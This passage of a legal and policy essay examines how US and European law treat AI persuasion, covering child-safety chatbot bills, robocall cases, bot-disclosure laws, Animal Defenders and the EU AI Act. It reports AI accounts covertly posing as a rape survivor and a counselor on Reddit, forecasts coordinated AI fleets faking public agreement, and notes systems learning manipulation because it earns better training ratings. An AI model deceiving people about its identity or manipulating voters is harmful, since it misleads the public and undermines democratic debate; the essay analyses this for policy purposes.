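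Most of these rules restrict methods of influence and leave opinions alone. A companion chatbot could still tell a 15-year-old what to think about the school bond. The ban on push notifications is close to *Rowan* because it stops a chatbot the child has used before from coming back uninvited. The rule on flattery is riskier. The committee's staff defended the June draft by saying it mostly covered speech that would get an adult into legal trouble if said to a child. That is true of sexual conversation but not of overpraising a child's poem. The June draft also tied excessive flattery to impairing the child's autonomy, while the final text covers praise "disproportionate to the context", which leaves more for an official or a jury to decide.

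The proposed federal GUARD Act goes further. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, and criminally penalize companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves or engage in sexually explicit conduct with them. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). A few days later, PYMNTS reported in *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026) that the full Senate had not scheduled a vote. In August, another Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some of them on chatbots. The proposals conflict with a package the House had already passed, according to Law360 in *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears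 Panel*. In mid-November, senators still hoped to add online-safety measures to the annual defense bill, according to Mollenkamp (2026) in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

### Checking everyone's age

A rule for children needs a way to identify them. Medill (2026) reports that the GUARD Act would make all chatbots verify each user's age. An adult would then have to prove her age before asking a chatbot about school bonds.

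Supporters can point to *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas required websites to verify that visitors were adults if more than a third of the site's material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3. Justice Thomas reasoned that states may keep such material from children, that this power includes checking ages, and that adults have no constitutional right to avoid the check. He therefore treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny. She argued that showing identification to a website differs from showing it to a shop clerk because people reasonably fear that somebody will keep a record of what they looked at.

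*Paxton* supports age checks for chatbots that produce sexual material. It gives much less support to checks on all chatbots, because the Court's reasoning began with speech that children have no right to receive. Most of what a chatbot tells a teenager, about algebra or the school vote, is lawful to say and to hear. In *Brown*, the Court refused to let California create a new category of speech unprotected for children, even for games with graphic violence. Adults may also reveal far more to a chatbot than to a pornographic website, including their illnesses and politics, so Kagan's worry about records is stronger for chatbots. Civil liberties groups have called the GUARD Act's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

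California's method is easier on adults. From 2027, a parent who sets up a phone or computer for a child can enter the child's age, and the device will tell apps the child's age bracket without identifying anyone. A company that doesn't determine ages can give everyone the protections meant for children. That avoids collecting documents, but adults could face a two-hour limit until the company actually knows they are adults. Even the older rule, which covers users a company "knows" are minors, raises privacy problems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that what a company knows may depend on how much data it collects, and that detecting suicidal thoughts may mean analyzing and storing very sensitive conversations.

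### What people can block for themselves

After *Playboy*, a government that wants to restrict speech for everybody has to explain why people cannot block it themselves. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for a technology policy think tank, uses similar reasoning to argue for parental controls and against age verification and blanket bans. Several companies already offer such controls. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's, turn off memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress, and Meta announced daily time limits for teenagers.

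Perhaps few parents will turn on such protections, just as few cable subscribers did. California's answer is to turn them on by default and let parents turn them off. This respects parents' choices better than a ban, but it puts the burden on families who want less protection, and a 17-year-old whose parents never link an account can't change anything. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) criticizes another federal bill for imposing a single approach on parents.

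Blocking is a good remedy for uninvited agents as long as they have to identify themselves. A phone could screen messages from agents the way it screens spam, and one refusal could cover every account a campaign uses. If such tools worked, the case for a general ban would be weak, since people who wanted the messages could still get them.

They would help much less against an assistant that steers its users. The resident can't block the slant in an answer about her taxes without blocking the answer. Another AI could check the answer for her, but a filter built on the list of techniques in *Spontaneous Persuasion* would have flagged all but three of the 7,657 replies. A useful filter would have to recognize when an assistant was serving someone else's interest, which is usually not evident from the wording.

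## Can the automation of speech justify special rules?

A volunteer for the school campaign may call a resident's cell phone and ask her to vote yes on the bond. If the campaign instead plays her a recording of the same volunteer reading the same words, it breaks federal law unless she has agreed to receive such calls. The campaign needs her consent for the second call because a machine delivers the message, not because the telephone network lacks room for it. American courts have accepted this kind of justification for decades.

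### The truck in Trenton

In the late 1940s a patrolman in Trenton, New Jersey, heard music and followed it to a truck near the municipal building, where a man named Kovacs began speaking through a loudspeaker, apparently about a labor dispute. A police judge convicted him under an ordinance that barred sound trucks, and other vehicles carrying instruments that emit "loud and raucous noises", from the public streets. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction 5 to 4 in *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949).

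Justice Stanley Reed, writing for three of the five, argued that a passer-by can refuse a pamphlet, but someone at home or on the street is "practically helpless to escape" a loudspeaker's noise unless the city steps in. Kovacs could still talk, hand out leaflets, or take his truck to a park. Sound trucks reached more people more cheaply, but Reed thought this "not enough to call forth constitutional protection" for something officials reasonably considered a nuisance.

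Two other justices in the majority went further. Felix Frankfurter denied that a sound truck deserves the rights of "the unaided human voice". Robert Jackson wrote that free speech does not include using amplifiers "to drown out the natural speech of others". But Jackson also called each medium "a law unto itself", with its own values and dangers. By that reasoning, a ruling about sound trucks does not settle how the law should treat chatbots.

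Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in Kovacs v. Cooper (1949), thought sound trucks deserved protection partly because they were cheap. A few people controlled the newspapers, radio stations and film studios, and speakers without money needed loudspeakers to reach a crowd. A law that restricts one medium therefore favors whoever owns the others. His argument applies well to AI. A tenants' group that could never afford canvassers can afford a chatbot, while a rich campaign can hire people even if the law restricts chatbots. Justice Stanley Reed, who voted to uphold the restriction on sound trucks, answered that speakers still had other cheap ways to reach the public. By that reasoning, a rule that left poor speakers with no cheap alternative would be harder to defend.

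### What the telephone law forbids

Automated calling brought the issue into people's homes. By the fall of 1991, more than 180,000 solicitors were using machines to call 7 million people a day, according to the federal appeals court decision in *Moser v. Federal Communications Commission* (9th Cir. 1995). One machine could dial up to 1,000 numbers an hour and play a recorded sales pitch to whoever answered. That December, Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act.

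The Act forbids anyone to call a home line with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" to deliver a message, unless the person called has expressly agreed beforehand. It exempts emergency calls and lets the FCC add exemptions, including for noncommercial calls. In 1992 the FCC exempted calls from tax-exempt nonprofits. A separate rule for cell phones covers both calls that use artificial or prerecorded voices and calls made with an automatic dialing system.

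The voice rules depend on what the listener hears. They cover a recording even if somebody dialed the number by hand, but not a live person speaking on the line, even if she makes 200 calls a day. The basic prohibition applies whatever the subject, so a recorded sermon needs consent just as a recorded offer of carpet cleaning does. The call itself must deliver the voice, though. According to the *TCPA Tracker* (2026), a newsletter on these cases, the Ninth Circuit held that the voice rules do not cover a text message containing a video if the recipient must choose to play it.

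Written messages have no voice, so the cell phone rule covers a chatbot that texts voters only if the campaign sends the texts with an automatic dialing system. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, so the rule usually doesn't cover a campaign that texts people from a voter list.

According to *After McLaughlin v. McKesson*, an article by a practicing lawyer (Tifft, 2025), a caller who breaks the rule owes $500 per violation, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. The total grows quickly when thousands of recipients sue together.

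### Why the courts upheld it

Kathryn Moser, president of a trade association for operators of calling machines, challenged the home-line rule. Her group argued that recorded calls were no more intrusive than live ones and made up only about 3 percent of solicitation calls, so banning them would do little for privacy. The FCC put the share of automated calls at 17 to 30 percent. A trial judge ruled for the association, but the Ninth Circuit reversed.

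The court treated the rule as content-neutral because the statute itself did not distinguish commercial calls from others. The FCC's exemption for nonprofits did, but the court had no jurisdiction to review it in that case. The court accepted that Congress could reduce intrusive calls without ending all of them. Callers could still use live speakers, recordings introduced by a live speaker, or recordings that people had agreed to hear. The court quoted Reed's line from *Kovacs* in reply to the objection that recordings were cheaper.

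Congress had also explained why a recorded call was worse than a live one. The machine "cannot interact with the customer except in preprogrammed ways", and the caller does not feel the frustration of the person called. People who wanted to get off a calling list had to listen to the end of the recording to learn whose list it was.

Richard Van Bergen, a candidate for governor of Minnesota in 1994, planned to call voters with recorded messages about his campaign. The state had just extended its law on calling machines to every message "regardless of its content", so he needed either prior consent or a live operator to ask for consent at the start of each call. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the law in *Van Bergen v. State of Minnesota* (1995).

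The court reasoned that a householder can put up a sign to keep canvassers away and can tell a live caller never to ring again. She can hang up on a recording but cannot tell it to stop calling, so the same caller may interrupt her repeatedly. The court therefore found the calls "uniquely intrusive due to the machine's inability to register a listener's response". It thought a live operator would add little to the cost, since one person could get consent, start the recording, and move on to the next call.

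### Laws that chose among messages

States that restricted only particular messages did worse in court. In September 2010, Robert Cahaly placed automated calls in six South Carolina legislative districts, targeting Democratic incumbents. One of them complained, and a judge issued six arrest warrants, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fourth Circuit: South Carolina's Automated Call Statute Is Unconstitutional* (2015). South Carolina's law barred automated sales calls and automated calls "of a political nature". *Selective anti-robocall statute violates First Amendment*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists the calls the law still allowed, including religious messages and genuine opinion surveys.

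In *Cahaly v. LaRosa* (2015), the federal appeals court for the region applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down. The state wanted to protect people at home, but a recorded survey disturbs them just as a recorded campaign message does. Cahaly did not get damages for his arrest, because the police had probable cause under the law as it then stood (Justia, *Cahaly v. LaRosa*, 2015).

Congress made a similar mistake in 2015, when it amended the cell phone rule to allow automated calls that collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls to voters sued. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the exception was unconstitutional. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the distinction was "about as content-based as it gets", since a call asking people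 to pay a government debt was legal but one asking for a campaign donation was not.

The consultants hoped the whole cell phone ban would fall with the exception. Seven justices removed only the exception, which ended the debt collectors' privilege without helping the consultants. Kavanaugh rejected the argument that a single exception showed Congress no longer cared about privacy, because the ban was still stopping tens of millions of calls a day. Justice Neil Gorsuch would have held that the ban itself was an unconstitutional restriction on speech based on its content. Most of the other justices focused on the exception, so the reasoning in the two 1995 appeals cases still matters.

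Together, these rulings let a legislature restrict automated calls, even those from candidates for office, as long as the law doesn't favor some subjects over others. A law that required consent for AI calls about elections but not about car insurance would repeat South Carolina's error.

### When the voice is synthetic

In January 2024, a robocall with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a ruling released on February 8, the FCC declared that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covers AI technology that generates human voices. Callers must follow the law's consent rule even if a live agent controls the voice, according to *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI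 Technologies* (2024), a law firm's post on Inside Global Tech. The FCC also refused to exempt technology that claimed to provide the "equivalent of a live agent", as quoted in JD Supra's *FCC Clarifies TCPA Rules*.

The ruling has less force now than when the FCC issued it. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute over fax advertisements, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that trial courts must interpret the 1991 law for themselves rather than treat the FCC's reading as binding. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke discusses the AI ruling among the FCC orders affected by the decision. A company sued over AI calls can now argue that its system's voice is not "artificial" in the sense Congress meant.

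That argument will probably fail, because the statute uses the word "artificial" and a computer-generated voice is artificial on any ordinary reading. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025), a lawyer's blog post, also concludes that callers still need consent. The details of the rule are more vulnerable. The FCC had required written consent for telemarketing calls with artificial voices. Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC's Prior Express Written Consent Requirement* reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that oral consent is enough.

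In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled that text messages are not "telephone calls" under the provision that lets people sue over do-not-call violations. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't affect the artificial-voice rule and that state laws may still provide a remedy. This leaves an odd gap for AI persuasion, because an AI needs a voter's consent to speak to her but often doesn't need it to send her the same argument in writing.

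### A machine that can take no for an answer

The 1995 courts had recorded messages in mind. An AI agent can answer questions and recognize "don't call me again" at any point, and a responsible campaign could program it to comply at once. The reason that persuaded the Eighth Circuit mostly does not apply to such an agent. An AI caller may even be easier to refuse than a human one, because hanging up on it doesn't hurt anyone's feelings.

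The other reasons hold up better. A machine still costs far less per conversation than a person does. A campaign that pays people has to stop calling those who are unlikely to listen, while an automated campaign can afford to call them again next week, and the extra calls burden the people who answer them. Congress's remark about frustration also still applies, in a sense. An AI can recognize that a person is angry, but being shouted at all evening won't make it stop calling early, as it might a volunteer.

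Reed and the Ninth Circuit held that a cheap method earns no special protection, but they did not hold that low cost is enough to justify a restriction. In both cases the government's reason was a nuisance to people who had not asked for the message. Low cost mattered because it made the nuisance common.

Under the four-part test, automation is therefore a good reason for a consent rule on uninvited AI calls. AI can repeat calls more cheaply than people can. This repetition causes a familiar harm, and requiring consent reduces that harm without restricting any opinion. The reason does not extend to a chatbot that the resident opens herself, since nothing interrupts her. It also does not cover the advantage that AI gained in the experiments from the speed and quantity of its claims, which the telephone law never tried to limit for anyone.

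### A counselor who did not exist

People who answer an AI call may suspect they are talking to a machine, but on social media an AI can join a discussion posing as an ordinary person. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million members. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

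For about four months, ending in March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without telling anyone. One version of the AI saw only the original post. A second imitated the style of comments that had earned deltas before. A third received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics that another model made from their posting history. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the personalized comments earned deltas about 18 percent of the time, the generic ones about 17 percent, the imitations about 9 percent, and ordinary users' comments about 3 percent. Nobody on the forum had said they suspected the accounts were AI.

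The comparison with people is rough, because the researchers measured the AI against whatever forum members wrote, including many hasty one-line replies, and because a delta records only what someone conceded that day. The small gap between personalized and generic comments matches the controlled experiments, in which tailoring added little. The more useful finding is that a community of practiced arguers did not notice the AI accounts.

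The moderators revealed the study in April 2025. AI accounts had posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counselor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that the subject was important, that asking for consent would have made the study impossible, and that one of them had checked each comment for harm before posting it. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied persuasion using the forum's old posts, without experimenting on its members.

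An ethics committee at the university had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

The invented biographies matter for the law. Readers can judge an argument without knowing who made it, but when someone writes "I counsel abuse victims, and this is what I see", they have to rely on the writer's experience. The study did not measure how much the biographies helped, so it does not show that they caused the high success rate.

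### One campaign, four hundred neighbors

The Zurich accounts worked one at a time. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026) warn about fleets of AI accounts that work together toward a goal set by one operator. Each account would keep a lasting identity and a memory, write in its own style, and adjust to how people responded. The fleets would not post identical text at the same moment, which often gave older bot networks away. The article is a forecast by researchers who study AI and online influence, and it does not measure the effect of any fleet.

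Their main fear is a false appearance of agreement. Suppose the resident reads a neighborhood forum where 400 accounts support the school bond, each for a slightly different reason. She will reasonably take this as evidence of what her neighbors think. If one campaign runs all 400 accounts, she has mistaken one participant in the debate for 400. Every sentence may be true, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. The bond's opponents can answer the arguments, but doing so won't correct the impression that the town has already made up its mind.

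A covert fleet misleads people about who is speaking, which is a different harm from flooding, where the volume of messages makes other people's speech hard to find. Four hundred identical leaflets signed by the campaign would be a nuisance, but nobody would mistake them for messages from 400 people. The resident also can't allow for the campaign's interest if she doesn't know the campaign is involved.

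This kind of deception is older than AI. Companies have paid people to write fake reviews, and automation makes the problem bigger by letting one person do what used to take an office full of staff. A rule against pretending to be many independent people should therefore apply whether a person or a machine writes the messages. Lawmakers would also have to tie the rule to some harm, because in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on lying about military medals and declined to hold that statements lose First Amendment protection merely because they are false.

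### California's bot law and the leaflets in Ohio

In 2018, California passed the best-known American law on undisclosed bots. It forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, with the intent to deceive them about the content of the message, in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. The law covers only platforms with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States and defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all "not the result of a person".

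Those conditions exclude many cases. The Zurich accounts were not selling anything or discussing how to vote in an election, and because a researcher checked each comment, a lawyer could argue that they were not bots. The law would more easily cover a fleet of accounts that posed as parents in the school vote, at least when an account falsely claimed to have children at the school. But it doesn't address how many accounts a campaign runs. If each of the 400 accounts carried a label, the resident would learn that machines had written the posts but not that one campaign ran all the accounts.

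The legislators kept the law narrow partly because of objections about anonymity. American law protects anonymous political speech. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a meeting in Westerville, Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the leading case on such speech, the Supreme Court ruled for her, partly because unpopular speakers may need anonymity to avoid retaliation. She had acted almost alone, so her plural signature slightly exaggerated how many people were behind the leaflets, but anyone at the meeting could see who was handing them out.

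In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argue that enforcing a bot-labeling rule can raise the problem in *McIntyre*, even though a label reading "automated" does not name anybody. When someone reports an unlabeled account as a bot, its owner may have to prove she is human, and the easiest way is to reveal who she is. They also point out that some bots are jokes or works of art that a label would spoil. They prefer rules aimed at particular harms to a duty to label every bot.

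In *The Disembodied First Amendment*, Cortez and Sage (2023) object to the trend of extending free-speech concerns to robots, and cite Lamo and Calo as an example. They want courts to protect commercial speech for the sake of human listeners and to give less weight to the interests of speakers that aren't human. This is a reasonable answer for a company's sales bots, but it doesn't help a person wrongly reported as a bot, who is a human speaker with a right to stay anonymous.

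Opponents could also deliberately file false reports. FIRE (2024) warned that rival campaigns would abuse the complaint process under an FCC proposal to require AI disclosures in broadcast political ads. The fairness doctrine invited the same tactic in the 1960s. On a neighborhood forum, a supporter of the bond could report every anonymous critic as a bot, and the critics who had the most to lose by giving their names would be the most likely to stop posting.

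## How do European courts and laws treat persuasive media?

European judges have been more willing than Judge Bork to treat the effectiveness of speech as a reason to protect it less. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a British ban on paid political advertising that covered television and radio but not newspapers or the internet. The court reasoned in part that broadcasting influences people more.

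The Court hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries, including Britain. The Court is separate from the European Union, which has 27 members and its own Charter of Fundamental Rights. But where a Charter right corresponds to one in the Convention, the two have the same meaning and scope, so the Court's rulings also affect how judges read EU laws on AI.

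### One test for every medium

Article 10 of the Convention protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". Its second paragraph allows restrictions for listed purposes, including public safety, health and "the rights of others". A court first asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether a law provided for the interference, and whether it pursued one of the listed purposes (a "legitimate aim"). Then it asks whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society". The parties in *Animal Defenders* disagreed over this last step, which requires the state to show a pressing social need, give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the restriction proportionate to its aim.

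The Court leaves national authorities some room for judgment here, called the margin of appreciation. This margin is narrow for speech on public issues but can be somewhat wider where European countries regulate a subject in very different ways.

Under Article 10, judges apply one test to all media and can weigh each medium's influence within it, openly saying that television sways people more than leaflets do. The drawback is that a speaker can't know beforehand how much that influence will count. American judges first decide which test applies, and that choice often settles the case, which is why so much has depended there on whether a medium is scarce or pervasive.

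### The girl in the cage

In 2005 Animal Defenders International, a London campaign group, launched "My Mate's a Primate" to oppose keeping and exhibiting primates and using them in television advertising. It wanted to broadcast a 20-second advertisement that opened on an animal's cage, where a girl in chains slowly emerged from the shadows. Captions compared a chimpanzee's mental age to a four-year-old's and offered viewers an information pack. In the final shot, a chimpanzee sat where the girl had been.

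The Broadcast Advertising Clearance Centre, which checked British television commercials, refused the advertisement because of the advertiser's political aims, though nobody had called it false or shocking. The Communications Act 2003 banned paid broadcast advertising by any body whose aims were "wholly or mainly of a political nature", and it defined politics broadly enough to include campaigning on most public issues. The ban did not stop companies from using performing chimpanzees in their commercials.

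The group lost in the High Court in 2006 and in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in 2008. Lord Bingham reasoned that the public will choose well if competing views meet on equal terms. He thought wealthy interests could prevent this by buying airtime until people accepted their aims "by dint of constant repetition". The ban was also part of a larger system that required broadcasters to be impartial and gave political parties free airtime.

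The group then took its case to the European Court of Human Rights, where it accepted a ban in the period before elections but argued that Parliament should let advocacy groups advertise on matters of public interest at other times.

### Nine votes to eight

The Court ruled for Britain by 9 votes to 8. The majority agreed that states had, in principle, little room to restrict this kind of speech, but gave great weight to how carefully Parliament had considered the ban. Expert and parliamentary bodies had reviewed the ban repeatedly since 1998 and supported keeping it, and Parliament had passed it without a dissenting vote.

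The majority said the central question was whether Parliament had stayed within its margin, not whether it should have chosen a less restrictive rule. A US court applying strict scrutiny would have asked the second question and probably struck down the ban. The majority thought the government had reasonable objections to the alternatives. If advocacy groups could advertise between elections, rich interests might create groups to speak for them, and could get around a spending cap by creating many. Judging each advertisement separately would invite delay and accusations of bias.

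The Court also took into account that the group could still join discussion programs, set up a charity to advertise on nonpolitical matters, and run the same advertisement in print or on the internet. Europe had no common rule, and 19 of the 34 countries the Court compared banned paid political advertising on air in some form.

Animal Defenders argued that it made no sense to single out broadcasting when newer media were so powerful. The majority answered that broadcasting had an "immediate and powerful effect", strengthened by the role of radio and television as familiar entertainment "in the intimacy of the home". It reasoned that because people choose what they look at online, information there did not have "the same synchronicity or impact". It saw no evidence that influence had shifted to newer media seriously enough, at least in Britain, to remove the need for special rules on broadcasting.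 The majority cited the court's earlier judgments, but no studies, to support its view of television's power, although the group had complained that the government never proved that power.

Five of the dissenting judges could not understand why the Court had ruled the other way in 2001, when a Swiss animal-protection group challenged an essentially identical ban. Ó Fathaigh (2013) also concludes that the majority in *Animal Defenders v UK* departed substantially from the earlier cases and introduced a new way of reviewing blanket bans. The five judges thought that careful debate in Parliament could not make up for a weak justification. They wrote that it was one thing to level the pitch and another to "lock the gates to the cricket field", because the ban kept small groups from competing on television at all for fear that they would lose.

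Judge Françoise Tulkens, joined by two others, thought that information from the internet and social networks was gradually coming to have as much impact as broadcasting, or more. Her view is probably more accurate today than the majority's, although the majority was judging only the evidence it had.

### Why the argument from power survived

European judges had less need than American ones to justify regulating broadcasting by the scarcity of frequencies, because Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows states to license broadcasters and cinemas. In 1993, the European Court of Human Rights held that the number of available frequencies could no longer justify Austria's public broadcasting monopoly. The Court struck down the monopoly but did not conclude that broadcasting should be treated like print. It called the state the "ultimate guarantor" of pluralism,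 meaning that the public should be able to hear a range of views.

This role gives the state duties as well as limits. In a later Italian case, which the *Animal Defenders* majority quoted, the Court said that a state must create a framework that guarantees pluralism in broadcasting, which a powerful group could otherwise dominate. European and American courts differ more over the role of government than over the power of television. Lord Bingham's level playing field depends on limiting some speakers so that others can be heard, which *Moody* does not allow in the United States.

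Bork's objection still has force in Europe. The best reply is that the British ban applied only to advertisers who paid for access to an influential medium, so a gifted speaker could still appear on a discussion program. On this view, the medium's power matters only when combined with unequal ability to buy access to it, which is a narrower argument than the one Bork rejected.

The ban also left officials less discretion than the FCC has over American stations. Someone still had to decide whether a group was political, but not whether its message was balanced or whether a station's license should be renewed. The drawback was that a harmless advertisement about chimpanzees stayed off the air.

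### Could a court say the same about chatbots?

Some of the Court's description fits conversational AI. People use it at home, often for personal matters, and in experiments it has persuaded people better than professionals did. According to Tech Policy Press' *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*, generative AI reaches more than a billion people, and looking for information became its leading use in six countries in 2025. An assistant that someone consults every day may be as familiar to them as television was in 2013.

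The rest of the Court's reasoning fits chatbots poorly. The Court seems to have used "synchronicity" to mean that a broadcast reaches a whole audience at once, which a million private conversations do not. It also thought that online material has less impact because people choose what to read, and people choose to open a chatbot. Single conversations have changed minds in experiments, but there is little evidence yet that chatbots as a medium sway a whole country.

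The majority also relied on the fact that advertisers would pay more for airtime than most campaign groups could afford. But chatbots are cheap, so a ban on political chatbots would take a useful tool away from groups like Animal Defenders.

The closest modern equivalent to the banned advertisement would be a paid political message inside the answers of a widely used assistant. Rich campaigns could buy more of these than poor ones, and the messages would reach people in a setting they trust. A parliament that studied the problem as thoroughly as Britain's did could probably defend a ban on such messages at the Strasbourg court. It would have much more trouble defending a ban on a campaign's own chatbot, which people visit by choice.

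### What the AI Act forbids

EU legislators have not relied on the power of the medium in this way. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans certain techniques of influence in Article 5(1)(a). The original draft covered only subliminal techniques likely to cause physical or psychological harm, and critics called it unclear and too weak. The final version is broader, but it applies only if four conditions hold at once:

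1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. They must do so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
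4. The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to those people or to others.

Suppose a European town votes on whether to build a school, and the yes campaign runs a chatbot. The campaign is using an AI system, so the first condition holds. The second is harder to judge because the Act defines none of the three kinds of technique. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describes manipulative techniques as ones that undermine a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances. A chatbot that gives voters a long list of reasons to build the school does not obviously do that.

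Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The Commission would generally excuse a system that sometimes produces false information if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards. But it does not intend this excuse to cover systems used in sensitive contexts where serious harm is likely, such as elections. A campaign could not easily rely on the excuse if nearly a third of its chatbot's claims were wrong, as they were for the most persuasive setup in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

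The ban can apply even if no person intends the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn it better ratings during training. A developer's free-speech claim in American law is also weakest when nobody chose the message. The ban does not apply to merely incidental behavior if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

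The third condition excludes what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes this as persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The influence must also be substantial, so a small shift in opinion is not enough.

The fourth condition is the main reason the ban will seldom apply to elections. Recital 29 of the Act's preamble describes significant harm as important damage to physical or psychological health or to financial interests, including damage that builds up over time. Being persuaded to vote for a school is not clearly any of these. The ban is better suited to scams, such as the European Commission's example of a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice. It might also cover a companion chatbot that pressures a lonely user for money. Violators face fines of up to €35 million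 or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Election chatbots and labels

The AI Act deals with elections more directly in its list of high-risk systems, which includes AI intended to influence the outcome of a vote or how people vote. Tools that only help a campaign with its internal organization are exempt. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight, but they can still argue for any position.

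These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027, because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The French presidential election, due in spring 2027, will take place before the duties apply.

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began on August 2. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), providers must design systems so that users know when they are interacting with AI, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Those who use AI must disclose deepfakes, and must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it or had editorial control.

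Only the duty to mark content came later for some companies. Providers whose systems were on the market before August had until December 2 to comply. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the extra time did not apply to telling people they are talking to a chatbot or to disclosing deepfakes.

A campaign that runs 400 accounts posing as neighbors on a forum could try to use the exception for human review by having a staff member approve each post, as the Zurich researchers say they did on Reddit. But the Act also requires somebody to hold editorial responsibility for the text, which a campaign hiding behind invented names would not want to claim. Like California's bot law, the Act's disclosure rule wouldn't reveal that one campaign ran all the accounts.

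### Manipulation as a risk of large models

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they will meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and biological and similar weapons.

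The code's description of manipulation addresses the worry about elections more closely than Article 5 does. It covers models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations, or of important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, and it doesn't require proof that a particular person was harmed. Signatories must test for this risk and reduce it before releasing a model.

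The code lets companies decide how to measure a model's persuasiveness and how much is too much. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union said such codes have "limited legal effect". They also don't cover small open models, which a campaign can train to persuade.

### Advertising rules and the platforms that left

The EU also regulates political advertising through Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 10, 2025. It covers messages by or for political actors, and messages designed to influence a vote or a piece of legislation, in any medium. It does not cover opinions expressed in a personal capacity. An advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and states who paid for it, which vote or law it concerns, and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups.

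Under the EU's regulation on political advertising, online advertisers may target people using personal data only if those people supplied the data themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people by sensitive characteristics such as religion or political opinion. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU generally cannot buy political advertising services. Because the regulation also covers work a campaign does in-house, it may apply to a campaign's own chatbot.

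None of these rules forbids any argument, but two of the biggest sellers of online advertising responded by leaving the EU market for political advertisements. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying them. Meta followed in July 2025, blaming unworkable requirements and legal uncertainty, and included advertisements on social issues in its withdrawal.

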